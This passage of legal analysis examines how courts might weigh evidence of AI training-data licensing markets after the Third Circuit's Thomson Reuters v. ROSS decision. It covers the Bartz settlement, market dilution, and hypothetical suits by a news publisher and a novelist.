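Many reported "AI deals" are mainly for uses other than training, such as letting a chatbot find a newspaper article and quote or summarize it in answer to a user's question. For that use, the developer needs a steady supply of new articles, and users see some of the licensed material. In training, the developer copies the text beforehand and the system learns patterns from it. ROSS used headnotes only for training, so a license to show headnotes to customers would be poor evidence of what ROSS should have paid.

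The Association of American Publishers did not separate training from display in its brief supporting Thomson Reuters. It listed almost seventy pairings of AI companies and content owners, without prices, as evidence of a market for training on text. Two AI search companies, ProRata and Perplexity, account for about a third of the list. Some of the announcements the brief cites also describe display, such as Microsoft's payments for content "surfaced by Copilot". The brief lists the American Journalism Project as a content owner, but it is a charity that funds local newsrooms. LexisNexis appears only as a buyer of news.

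The brief also puts the market for training data at $6 billion now and $52.4 billion in a decade. Those figures come from a market-research report that covers images, video and audio as well as text, so they cannot show how much developers spend on text, let alone legal text.

Some contracts cover both uses for a single fee. *AI Copyright Litigation v. Licensing*, a survey by Argyle, Bradley and other law students at Tulane University, reports that OpenAI agreed to pay the most prominent publishers more than $10 million a year. The deals allow OpenAI to train on the publishers' articles, including paywalled ones, and its chatbot cites the publishers in its answers. Unless the contract prices each use separately, it is unclear how much of the fee is for training.

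When music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, Stratton reports, Anthropic questioned whether OpenAI's deals were really about training, given OpenAI's view that training is fair use. The publishers' expert replied with press coverage and company statements saying that the licenses permitted training. Stratton also says that developers have called some licenses "access" agreements, perhaps to protect their fair-use defense.

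A court can read the contract clause that says what the buyer may do with the text and see whether the fee changes if the buyer gives up training, so the deal's label should not matter much. Press releases are a poor substitute for the contract because each company has its own reasons for describing a deal as it does.

### Offers, agencies and collective licenses

An owner without a signed license can point to a price list or a standing offer, but these prove only that it was willing to sell. A legal publisher could offer headnotes to AI developers at $1,000 each and have no customers a year later. Offers are much more persuasive when the owner can also produce inquiries, negotiations and sales.

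Licensing agencies make it easier to buy licenses from many owners at once, and Barcott describes several new agencies. Created by Humans represents authors who want to license books for training, individually or in groups, and Calliope Networks has designed a "license to scrape" for people who make YouTube videos. Some image-licensing firms have formed the Dataset Providers Alliance. Barcott works for an advocacy group and has signed up with Created by Humans, so he has an interest in the market's success. The agencies are a sign that entrepreneurs expect demand, which is relevant to whether a market is likely to develop. Published sales figures from the agencies would be better evidence of an actual market.

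A collective license goes further by offering many owners' works on standard terms. The Copyright Clearance Center announced one for training AI systems in March 2025, and the Association of American Publishers relies on it as a sign of a viable market. The Center's photocopying licenses had helped publishers win *Texaco*, but companies had already been buying those licenses for years. The Center described the training license as "coming soon" in the title of its 2025 announcement. A court should ask how many developers have bought it since and which works it includes.

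A collective license covers only the owners who join and the works they include. If a legal publisher joins but leaves out its headnotes, the license shows that developers can pay for other text, but it doesn't show that they can pay for headnotes. It still weakens a general claim that paying is impractical, because a developer can license text from many publishers through one contract.

Stratton counts about fifty publicly reported licenses for large language models, plus nearly 4,000 that Dow Jones signed with news publishers. The Dow Jones licenses mainly allow its research service, Factiva, to use articles in AI-written summaries, so they add little evidence of a price for training. They are strong evidence, however, that a company can make thousands of small deals, which developers often say is impossible.

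### The *Bartz* settlement

The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers in *Bartz* is the best-known sum in AI copyright and is easy to misuse. It covered roughly half a million books, or about $3,000 each. Mills reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026 and calls it a "benchmark" for developers that train on unlicensed material. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025), a paper on academic publishing, lists the settlement among the signs of market harm.

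Both treat the payment as if it were for training, but Judge Alsup had already held that the training was fair use. The remaining dispute was over Anthropic's downloading and keeping of pirated books. According to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, 2025), Alsup noted that Anthropic downloaded at least five million books from the pirate library LibGen and two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror.

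The settlement price reflected what Anthropic could have lost at trial. US law lets owners of registered works claim damages without proving any loss, normally at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For half a million books, those damages could range from $375 million to $75 billion. A company facing that risk may sensibly pay $1.5 billion even if it would never have paid $3,000 for permission to train on an average book.

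The payments also did not track the books' value as training data. A book qualified only if its copyright had been registered in time, which is partly why the settlement covered far fewer books than Anthropic had downloaded. One book could therefore bring in about $3,000 while an equally useful one brought in nothing because it had not been registered in time. The settlement released only past claims, whereas a license permits future use of the work.

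The Anthropic settlement figure is fairly close to HarperCollins's $5,000, but neither confirms the other because the payments were for different things. Microsoft bought three years of permission in a negotiated deal, while Anthropic paid to end a lawsuit over piracy. The settlement gives developers a strong reason to obtain their copies lawfully, but they can do that by buying a book in a shop, without buying a training license.

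### A price per word for headnotes

One way to estimate a missing price is to use a price from another market. The example below uses the HarperCollins price and assumes that a nonfiction book has 80,000 words of six characters each, including the following space. It also assumes that every headnote is 800 characters long, the limit in the editors' guidelines that Montgomery-Reeves cites, so the estimate is probably too high.

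| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price per word | $5,000 ÷ 80,000 words | 6.25 cents |
| Length of the headnotes | 2,243 × 800 characters | 1,794,400 characters |
| Number of words | 1,794,400 ÷ 6 | About 299,000 |
| Price for three years | 299,000 × 6.25 cents | About $18,700 |

The three-year fee comes to about $8.33 per headnote and, in total, is less than the price of four books. A ROSS ad reproduced in Thomson Reuters's brief offered the service from $69 a month. At that rate, 23 subscribers would have covered the fee within a year.

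The total is tiny partly because it covers only the 2,243 headnotes in the judgment, fewer than a developer would want to license. The same rate applied to all 28 million headnotes would give about $233 million. Neither figure is a sensible valuation of Westlaw, because a buyer would want to search the whole collection and choose from it, as the memo writers did, but might use only a small fraction.

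A price per word also assumes that all words are equally useful. HarperCollins's fee, by contrast, was $5,000 per book, regardless of length. A developer building a legal search engine would also pay for how Westlaw classifies headnotes and links them to opinions, which it could not get by buying the same number of words from a history publisher.

One nonfiction book makes little difference to a general AI model, and Microsoft could replace it with another. HarperCollins also had no product like Westlaw to protect from competition. Thomson Reuters would have demanded much more from a Westlaw rival, if it had been willing to sell a license at all.

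The price of a license also has an upper limit, because ROSS would not have paid more for the headnotes than it would have cost to do without them, including the cost of a later launch. A credible valuation would therefore start with the time the headnotes saved and the revenue ROSS could earn from an earlier launch, rather than with the price of a book.

Even a good valuation would not settle the fourth factor, because the harm from widespread copying also depends on how many companies would have paid for a license. A fee of $18,700 would be trivial to Thomson Reuters, but if a thousand companies would each have paid it, the loss would be $18.7 million. If ROSS was the only possible buyer, the loss would be little more than its one fee.

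### The developers' evidence

Developers mainly argue that a few large deals do not make a workable market. OpenAI told the Copyright Office, in comments Stratton quotes, that the scale and diversity of online information make licensing every work "effectively impossible". Steven Peterson, an economist for Anthropic, argued in the music publishers' case that a market requiring thousands or millions of separate transactions would fail. Barcott quotes him as calling such a market "impracticable" but argues that the deals signed since then have all but disproved his claim.

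Licensing deals such as those with News Corp and HarperCollins disprove less than Barcott thinks. Each covers a great many works with one negotiation, while Peterson was concerned with the cost of dealing with huge numbers of owners. The owner of a small cooking blog might accept $20 for its text, but finding that owner, agreeing on terms and checking who wrote the recipes could easily cost more.

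Stratton, a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, answers that developers should license works from professional publishers and leave the rest of the internet for a separate debate. He notes that Books3, a pirated collection that developers used for training, held about 190,000 books, while a license with one publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles, and that the association has only about 110 members. Based on these figures, the number of negotiations seems manageable for books.

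His figures for news support his argument less well. Licenses with fifteen large news groups would cover 9.91 percent of the web addresses in OpenWebText, a collection of online text used for training, and 12.04 percent of those in a later version. Fifteen contracts is not many, but they would leave out roughly nine-tenths of the addresses. The figures support a market for professional news, but they don't show that a developer could license everything it currently uses.

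The cost of the licenses is a separate problem from the cost of negotiating them. At HarperCollins's price, licensing seven million books for three years would cost $35 billion. The total could be lower, because Anthropic's pirated collections probably included many duplicates and a bulk buyer would expect a discount. But a developer could use a calculation like this to argue that prices from small deals can't be applied to millions of books. An owner could reply that a high price is a reason to train on fewer books, and that an expensive product can still have a market.

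Some works have no owner that a buyer can find. A publisher may have closed decades ago without clear records of who inherited its rights, or an author may have used a false name. Nobody can sell a license for such a book, and a voluntary collective license does not help because the missing owner never joined. This is good evidence against a market for those books, but it does not help a developer that copied a new novel whose publisher is easy to find.

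Most of the deals came after the first wave of lawsuits, which gives some support to Sag's point that some buyers pay only to avoid a lawsuit. Stratton suspects the opposite distortion, that developers have held back from licensing because each deal would weaken their fair-use defense. Both could be true, since a developer might pay a newspaper that is likely to sue while declining to pay thousands of authors who probably won't.

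A cheap or free substitute is the most practical evidence that a training license would not sell. In ROSS's case, free judicial opinions would have kept the price of headnotes down. The price might still have been above zero, because writing questions from opinions took longer than writing them from headnotes.

For books, the substitute for a license may be a printed copy. Chakrabarty describes how Anthropic cut millions of printed books from their bindings, scanned them and threw away the originals. Alsup held that this was fair use for books the company had bought. If other courts agree, a developer can choose between a $5,000 license and a secondhand paperback that costs a few dollars, plus the cost of scanning. Most of the price difference would then pay for clean files, convenience and protection from a lawsuit.

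Microsoft made its deal with HarperCollins before *Bartz*, when no court had ruled on whether training a generative model was fair use. Three-year licenses from late 2024 should begin to expire in late 2027, and by then developers may know much more about what they can do without permission. If they renew at similar prices for books they could lawfully buy and scan, owners will have much better evidence that the license has value apart from the threat of a lawsuit.

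## Using the ruling in other AI cases

Good evidence of a licensing market helps a copyright owner only if the court will count it. The ROSS decision binds federal trial courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. It also binds later Third Circuit panels unless the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it. Judges elsewhere can follow it if they find it persuasive.

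Many of the best-known generative-AI suits are in New York and California, where the appeals courts have their own precedents on lost license fees. In New York, a publisher can cite *Texaco* without needing a Third Circuit ruling, and a developer can respond with *Bill Graham Archives*. In California, a trial judge who reads *Tresóna* as Judge Chhabria did can't count lost license fees for a transformative use as market harm, regardless of the Third Circuit's view.

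The ruling has more reach because many AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, where copyright owners can usually sue them. But a company can ask the judge to transfer the case to where its staff and documents are, such as San Francisco. A judge there would generally follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of copyright law, and the owner would lose the benefit of the ROSS decision.

Even a judge in Philadelphia, who must follow the decision's legal rules, could reach a different result. The judge could no longer reject a claim of harm to a licensing market merely because the copyright owner had never sold a training license, but could still find that a chatbot's purpose differs from a novel's much more than ROSS's purpose differed from Westlaw's.

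### Differences a chatbot developer would stress

A developer of generative AI would probably point to four facts about ROSS:

- It competed directly with the company whose material it copied.
- Its finished product had much the same purpose as Westlaw.
- Its system generated nothing and only returned passages that judges had written.
- It could have used ten million free opinions, and chose headnotes because they were quicker.

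Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, made a similar comparison with the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and added that headnotes are relatively uncreative. ROSS narrowly won the second factor because headnotes are largely factual, so a company that trained on novels would probably lose it.

Direct competition matters most when the claimed harm is lost sales. ROSS wanted lawyers to use its product instead of Westlaw, whereas few people choose between a general chatbot and a particular novel. News is a harder case, since some readers ask a chatbot what happened instead of opening a newspaper. A company that trained a legal chatbot on Westlaw's headnotes would be in nearly the same position as ROSS, even if the chatbot wrote new text.

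At the June hearing, Judge Bove described ROSS's use of the headnotes in two ways, according to Baker Botts' *Third Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Ross v. Reuters* (2026). The first was as a "cheat sheet" for public opinions that ROSS could have analyzed itself, and the second was as training material for a materially different technology. Chatbot developers can claim the second description more easily than ROSS could, because no free text contains the substance of a new novel. A copyright owner could reply that the developer could have used other text, such as older books whose copyright has expired.

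The court noted, in words that Mills quotes, that ROSS's system "cannot generate original expression". A chatbot can, which helps its developer on the first factor because fair use is meant to leave room for new expression. This ability helps less on the fourth factor, because a chatbot can write thousands of novels, whereas ROSS could never have flooded the market with new headnotes. Copyright owners have based a separate theory of harm on that ability.

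### How lawyers and advocates read the decision

According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative-AI case, but copyright lawyers still expected parties in pending AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately. Brinsa similarly says that anyone who reads the decision as a ruling on ChatGPT "is reading something that isn't there", but that the court's method could spread further than its holding.

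World IP Review's *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no ‘ordinary copyright case’* disputes the court's description of the case because plaintiffs and judges may reuse the ruling's framing of fair use. But an ordinary case can still influence later ones. The court applied ordinary copyright principles, so copyright owners can ask other judges to apply them to other products. If it had invented a special rule for AI search engines, chatbot developers could easily have argued that the rule didn't apply to them.

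Two advocacy groups with similar names reacted very differently to the ruling. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, stated its position in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance, which favors wider access to knowledge, used the title of its response to accuse the court of doing "a disservice to fair use". Its other complaint, about the merger doctrine, would be little help to a company that trained on novels.

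In *First of Its Kind Decision Finds AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, the Copyright Alliance said Judge Bibas's 2025 decision confirmed an "obvious" potential market for using copyrighted material in AI training, and pointed to the growing number of licensing deals. But Bibas was describing the market for data to train legal AIs. He did not say that every novel, song and photograph has an obvious training market, and an owner who cites him for that overstates his ruling.

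Other readers of the 2025 decision were more divided. JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn’t Say About Fair Use* says Bibas's willingness to assume a potential market for training data is one part of the ruling that could carry over to generative AI, despite the differences in the facts. Bibas ruled against ROSS even though it had argued that Thomson Reuters "never would participate" in such a market. But lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *AI Fair-Use Ruling Lays First Marker as OpenAI, Meta Cases Loom* disagreed about how his analysis of market harm would apply to large language models. One of them, Aaron Moss, thought the finding that the use was not transformative was more useful to copyright owners, because it showed that these cases are not only about whether an AI system's output infringes.

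After the hearing, the law firm Sterne Kessler predicted that some courts, including the Third Circuit, might recognize emerging licensing markets for training data. This turned out to be right. Recognizing such a market gives the copyright owner an argument under the fourth factor, but a court still has to decide how much weight to give the harm and what the other three factors show.

Mills reads the ruling much more broadly, to mean that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That conflicts with the same article's description of the ruling's scope as "deliberately narrow". Suppose medical researchers train a program on novels by fifty writers to find early signs of dementia in people's writing, and the novels' publishers sell training licenses. The program outputs only a risk score for a patient's letters. If the existence of a licensing market decided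 the case, the researchers would lose. Under the usual test, they would have a strong first-factor argument, no reader would use the program instead of a novel, and a court might not count the unpaid license fee as market harm because the use was transformative. They could still lose under that test, but the existence of a licensing market would not be enough on its own.

### The Supreme Court and the pending suits

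The Third Circuit refused a rehearing on December 2, 2026. ROSS ordinarily has 90 days from that date, until March 2, 2027, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, although the Court can extend the deadline. The Court accepts very few such requests and usually prefers issues on which appeals courts have disagreed. ROSS could argue that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings for Google, but those cases did not involve AI training. If the Court refuses, the decision will remain binding in the Third Circuit, but the refusal would not mean the justices agree with it.

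Authors, news outlets, music labels and others have filed dozens of suits over AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on October 19, less than three weeks after the Third Circuit released its opinion. Mills reports that they accuse the company of scraping their websites and bypassing technical barriers meant to prevent scraping. The claim about bypassing barriers partly avoids the argument about licensing markets, because a court could find that training was fair use and still hold a developer liable for how it got the text.

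Developers might also pay publishers to get past technical barriers even if training needs no permission, but those fees would be evidence of demand for access, not for training licenses.

### Market dilution

Market dilution is harm from many AI-made works that compete with the originals without copying them. Suppose 1,000 romance novelists each sell 1,000 copies a year. People then use a chatbot trained on those novels to write new romances, which take 200,000 of the million sales. The average novelist loses 200 sales, even though no AI-written romance repeats anyone's sentences or plot.

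Licensing harm would arise even if the chatbot never wrote a romance, because the developer trained on the books without paying the fee the author could have charged. With dilution, the author loses readers, and the loss depends on how people use the chatbot after it is trained. A license fee would make up for the licensing harm but not necessarily for the lost readers. An author who expected the chatbot to take 200 sales a year would want a higher fee, or might refuse to license the book at all.

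Dilution also avoids the circularity objection, because it concerns lost sales rather than unpaid licensing fees. Judge Chhabria, who preferred it to licensing harm in *Kadrey*, expected the effect to vary with the kind of book and the author's fame. He thought readers would still want Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, but that large numbers of AI-written books might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of dilution.

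Judge Alsup rejected the theory two days earlier in *Bartz*. He compared the authors' complaint to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. In his view, copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria answered that the comparison ignored scale, since a chatbot lets one person produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and effort. The Copyright Office sided with the authors on this issue in its 2025 report, but admitted it was in "uncharted territory".

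Both judges had a point, but scale alone doesn't explain why the loss should count as a copyright harm, since cheap printing presses also increased competition among authors. The better argument is that the developer, unlike a human reader, copied whole books to build the system that now competes with them. The copying is therefore part of the cause, though it is difficult to say how large a part, and the court in *Kadrey* did not have to decide.

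The AI Coalition for Data Integrity asked the Third Circuit to treat dilution as a "recognized and compelling" harm, separate from lost license fees. The court had little reason to decide whether it is one, given the facts of the case. ROSS's system wrote no headnotes, so it could not have diluted a market for them, and Thomson Reuters could make the simpler claim that a rival had taken its customers.

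The court's reasoning may still help owners who claim dilution. It counted Westlaw's lost customers even though ROSS never showed those customers a headnote. That makes it harder for a developer in the Third Circuit to argue that a sale counts as lost only if the customer received copied text. But ROSS set out to replace one product, Westlaw, whereas dilution spreads small losses across thousands of works. The JD Supra article quotes the narrower view that copyright's concern is "specific, granular substitution for specific, granular works". ROSS's conduct fits that description fairly well, but AI-generated romance novels that compete with the genre as a whole do not.

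### A news publisher with signed licenses

The first hypothetical case is in federal court in Philadelphia, so the ROSS decision binds the judge. A newspaper publisher has 60,000 online subscribers who each pay $100 a year. It has also licensed its articles to two AI developers for $2 million a year each. A third developer copied 400,000 old articles from the publisher's free web pages and trained a general chatbot on them without paying.

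The judge first has to identify the markets. The publisher claims two, one for news subscriptions and one for training licenses. The developer says its chatbot belongs to a different market, because people also use it to write emails, fix computer code and plan holidays. ROSS could not make a similar argument about its search engine. The publisher can reply to the developer that a product with many functions may still compete in one of them, and the judge should probably consider news on its own.

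To show lost subscriptions, the publisher offers a survey in which 600 former subscribers say they canceled because they now get their news from the chatbot. At $100 each, that is $60,000 a year. This resembles the evidence that some law firms switched from Westlaw to ROSS, and it includes a dollar amount. But the developer can persuasively answer that the chatbot gets current news by searching the web when a user asks, whereas the copying at issue was of old articles used for training. If readers left because of the chatbot's summaries of current news, the publisher may have a claim over those summaries, but the training did not cause that loss.

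The developer would also argue that it could have built an equally good chatbot without this newspaper's articles. If it has tested a chatbot trained without them and users can't tell the difference, it has evidence of a kind ROSS never produced. Without a test, the burden of proof favors the publisher. Even so, the argument that the chatbot substitutes for the newspaper is weaker than the substitution argument against ROSS, because the two companies in that case openly sold the same service.

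The publisher's licensing claim is much stronger than Thomson Reuters's was, because two licensees already pay it. The developer will ask to see the contracts. Suppose each licensee pays $500,000 for training and $1.5 million for a live feed of new articles and the right to quote them. Only $1 million of the $4 million total is then for the use in dispute. The other $3 million shows that the newspaper is valuable, but it is poor evidence of a market for training on old articles.

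The $1 million from the two licensees is good evidence of a market for training data. The old articles were free to read online, so the licensees were not buying access, and each contract sets a separate price for training. The developer can still argue that the licensees paid only to avoid being sued, so their emails about why they signed would help the judge.

The judge then has to decide whether to count the unpaid fee, and the fourth factor probably depends on that decision. If the training was only modestly transformative, the ROSS decision and *TVEyes* support counting the fee. The publisher would then very likely win the factor, since widespread free copying would threaten $1 million a year in existing income. If the training was highly transformative, the developer will ask the judge to follow *Bill Graham Archives* and exclude the fee. The ROSS decision apparently doesn't address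 that argument, so a judge in Philadelphia would have some freedom to accept it.

The publisher could also claim dilution, but its news reporting is fairly well protected from that. A chatbot can't reliably report how the town council voted unless somebody attended the meeting or published the result. The publisher's recipes, travel guides and advice columns are more exposed because a chatbot can write those without a reporter.

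The developer may also argue that the chatbot benefits the public, but this argument has the same problem it had for ROSS. Copying the articles produced little benefit unless they improved the chatbot, and if they improved it much, they were probably worth paying for.

The publisher could win on the fourth factor and still lose the case if the judge thought the training highly transformative and gave that more weight. The publisher's best route is therefore to show that answering questions about the news is an important part of what the developer sells, which would weaken the developer's argument on the first factor and support the publisher's claims on the fourth.

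### A novelist who never offered a license

In the second case, the same developer bought one copy of each of a novelist's six crime novels, scanned them and trained the chatbot on them. The novelist, who also sues in Philadelphia, has never offered a training license and says she would have refused one. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz*, she can't rely on piracy, because the developer bought her books.

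The novelist's ordinary market is readers who buy crime novels. The judge first asks whether the chatbot supplies her books or close copies of them. If it can print whole chapters on request, she has a conventional claim that it substitutes for her books, and she hardly needs a new theory. But if the developer's tests produce only an occasional short phrase from her work, this part of the factor favors the developer, because nobody would use those phrases instead of reading the novel.

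The ROSS decision gives some support to the novelist's claim to a lost license fee. The absence of outside licenses did not defeat Thomson Reuters, and under *Castle Rock* she does not lose her rights by staying out of a market. But the Third Circuit also relied on the fact that Thomson Reuters trained its own AI products on headnotes, whereas the novelist trains no AI. She has to show that someone would pay to train on crime fiction and that novelists would generally agree to sell.

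Contracts for other novels would help her most. A deal for nonfiction is less useful because a developer may want accurate information, which it wouldn't look for in a murder mystery. Under *Campbell*, what creators do in general matters more than her own refusal to license. She has a decent case for a potential market if her publisher licenses hundreds of other crime novels for training. But if hardly any novelists will license their work, her refusal looks typical, and the market may never develop.

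The developer has to prove that there is no licensing market for the training data, so thin evidence on both sides helps the novelist. As with the newspaper, though, the judge may exclude the lost licensing fee if the training is highly transformative. That finding is more likely for the novelist, because a chatbot that also writes code and answers medical questions has less in common with a crime novel than with a newspaper. If the fee is excluded, her only remaining argument for market harm is dilution.

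She may have her best evidence here. Suppose her sales fell from 10,000 copies a year to 7,000 after AI-written crime novels became common in online shops, while sales of comparable fiction in categories with few AI-written books fell by 10 percent. Without the AI-written novels, she might have expected to sell 9,000 copies, so an economist could attribute the 2,000-copy difference to them. At a royalty of $2 a copy, she has lost $4,000 a year.

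The developer would first argue that other companies' chatbots wrote many of those books. That argument is fairly weak, because courts ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. Its much better argument is that the chatbot trained on millions of books and would write crime novels just as well without her six, so her sales would still fall to 7,000.

She can try to answer by treating all the copied crime novels together. Otherwise each novelist would lose for the same reason, even if training on all the novels had ruined the market. The comparison would then be with a chatbot trained on no crime fiction still in copyright. It could still be trained on the Sherlock Holmes stories and the earliest Agatha Christie novels, which anyone may copy. If it could write modern thrillers that sold equally well, the copying would have caused little of the loss. If its books were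 noticeably worse or old-fashioned, training on the newer novels probably caused much of the loss.

A developer could run that experiment, but training a second model would be expensive, and few novelists could pay for it. If nobody ran it, the judge would have to decide which side the missing evidence counts against. If the burden of proof works as it did against ROSS, it would count against the developer. But the judge would first have to accept that copyright protects a novelist from books that copy nothing from hers, and the Third Circuit has not decided whether it does.
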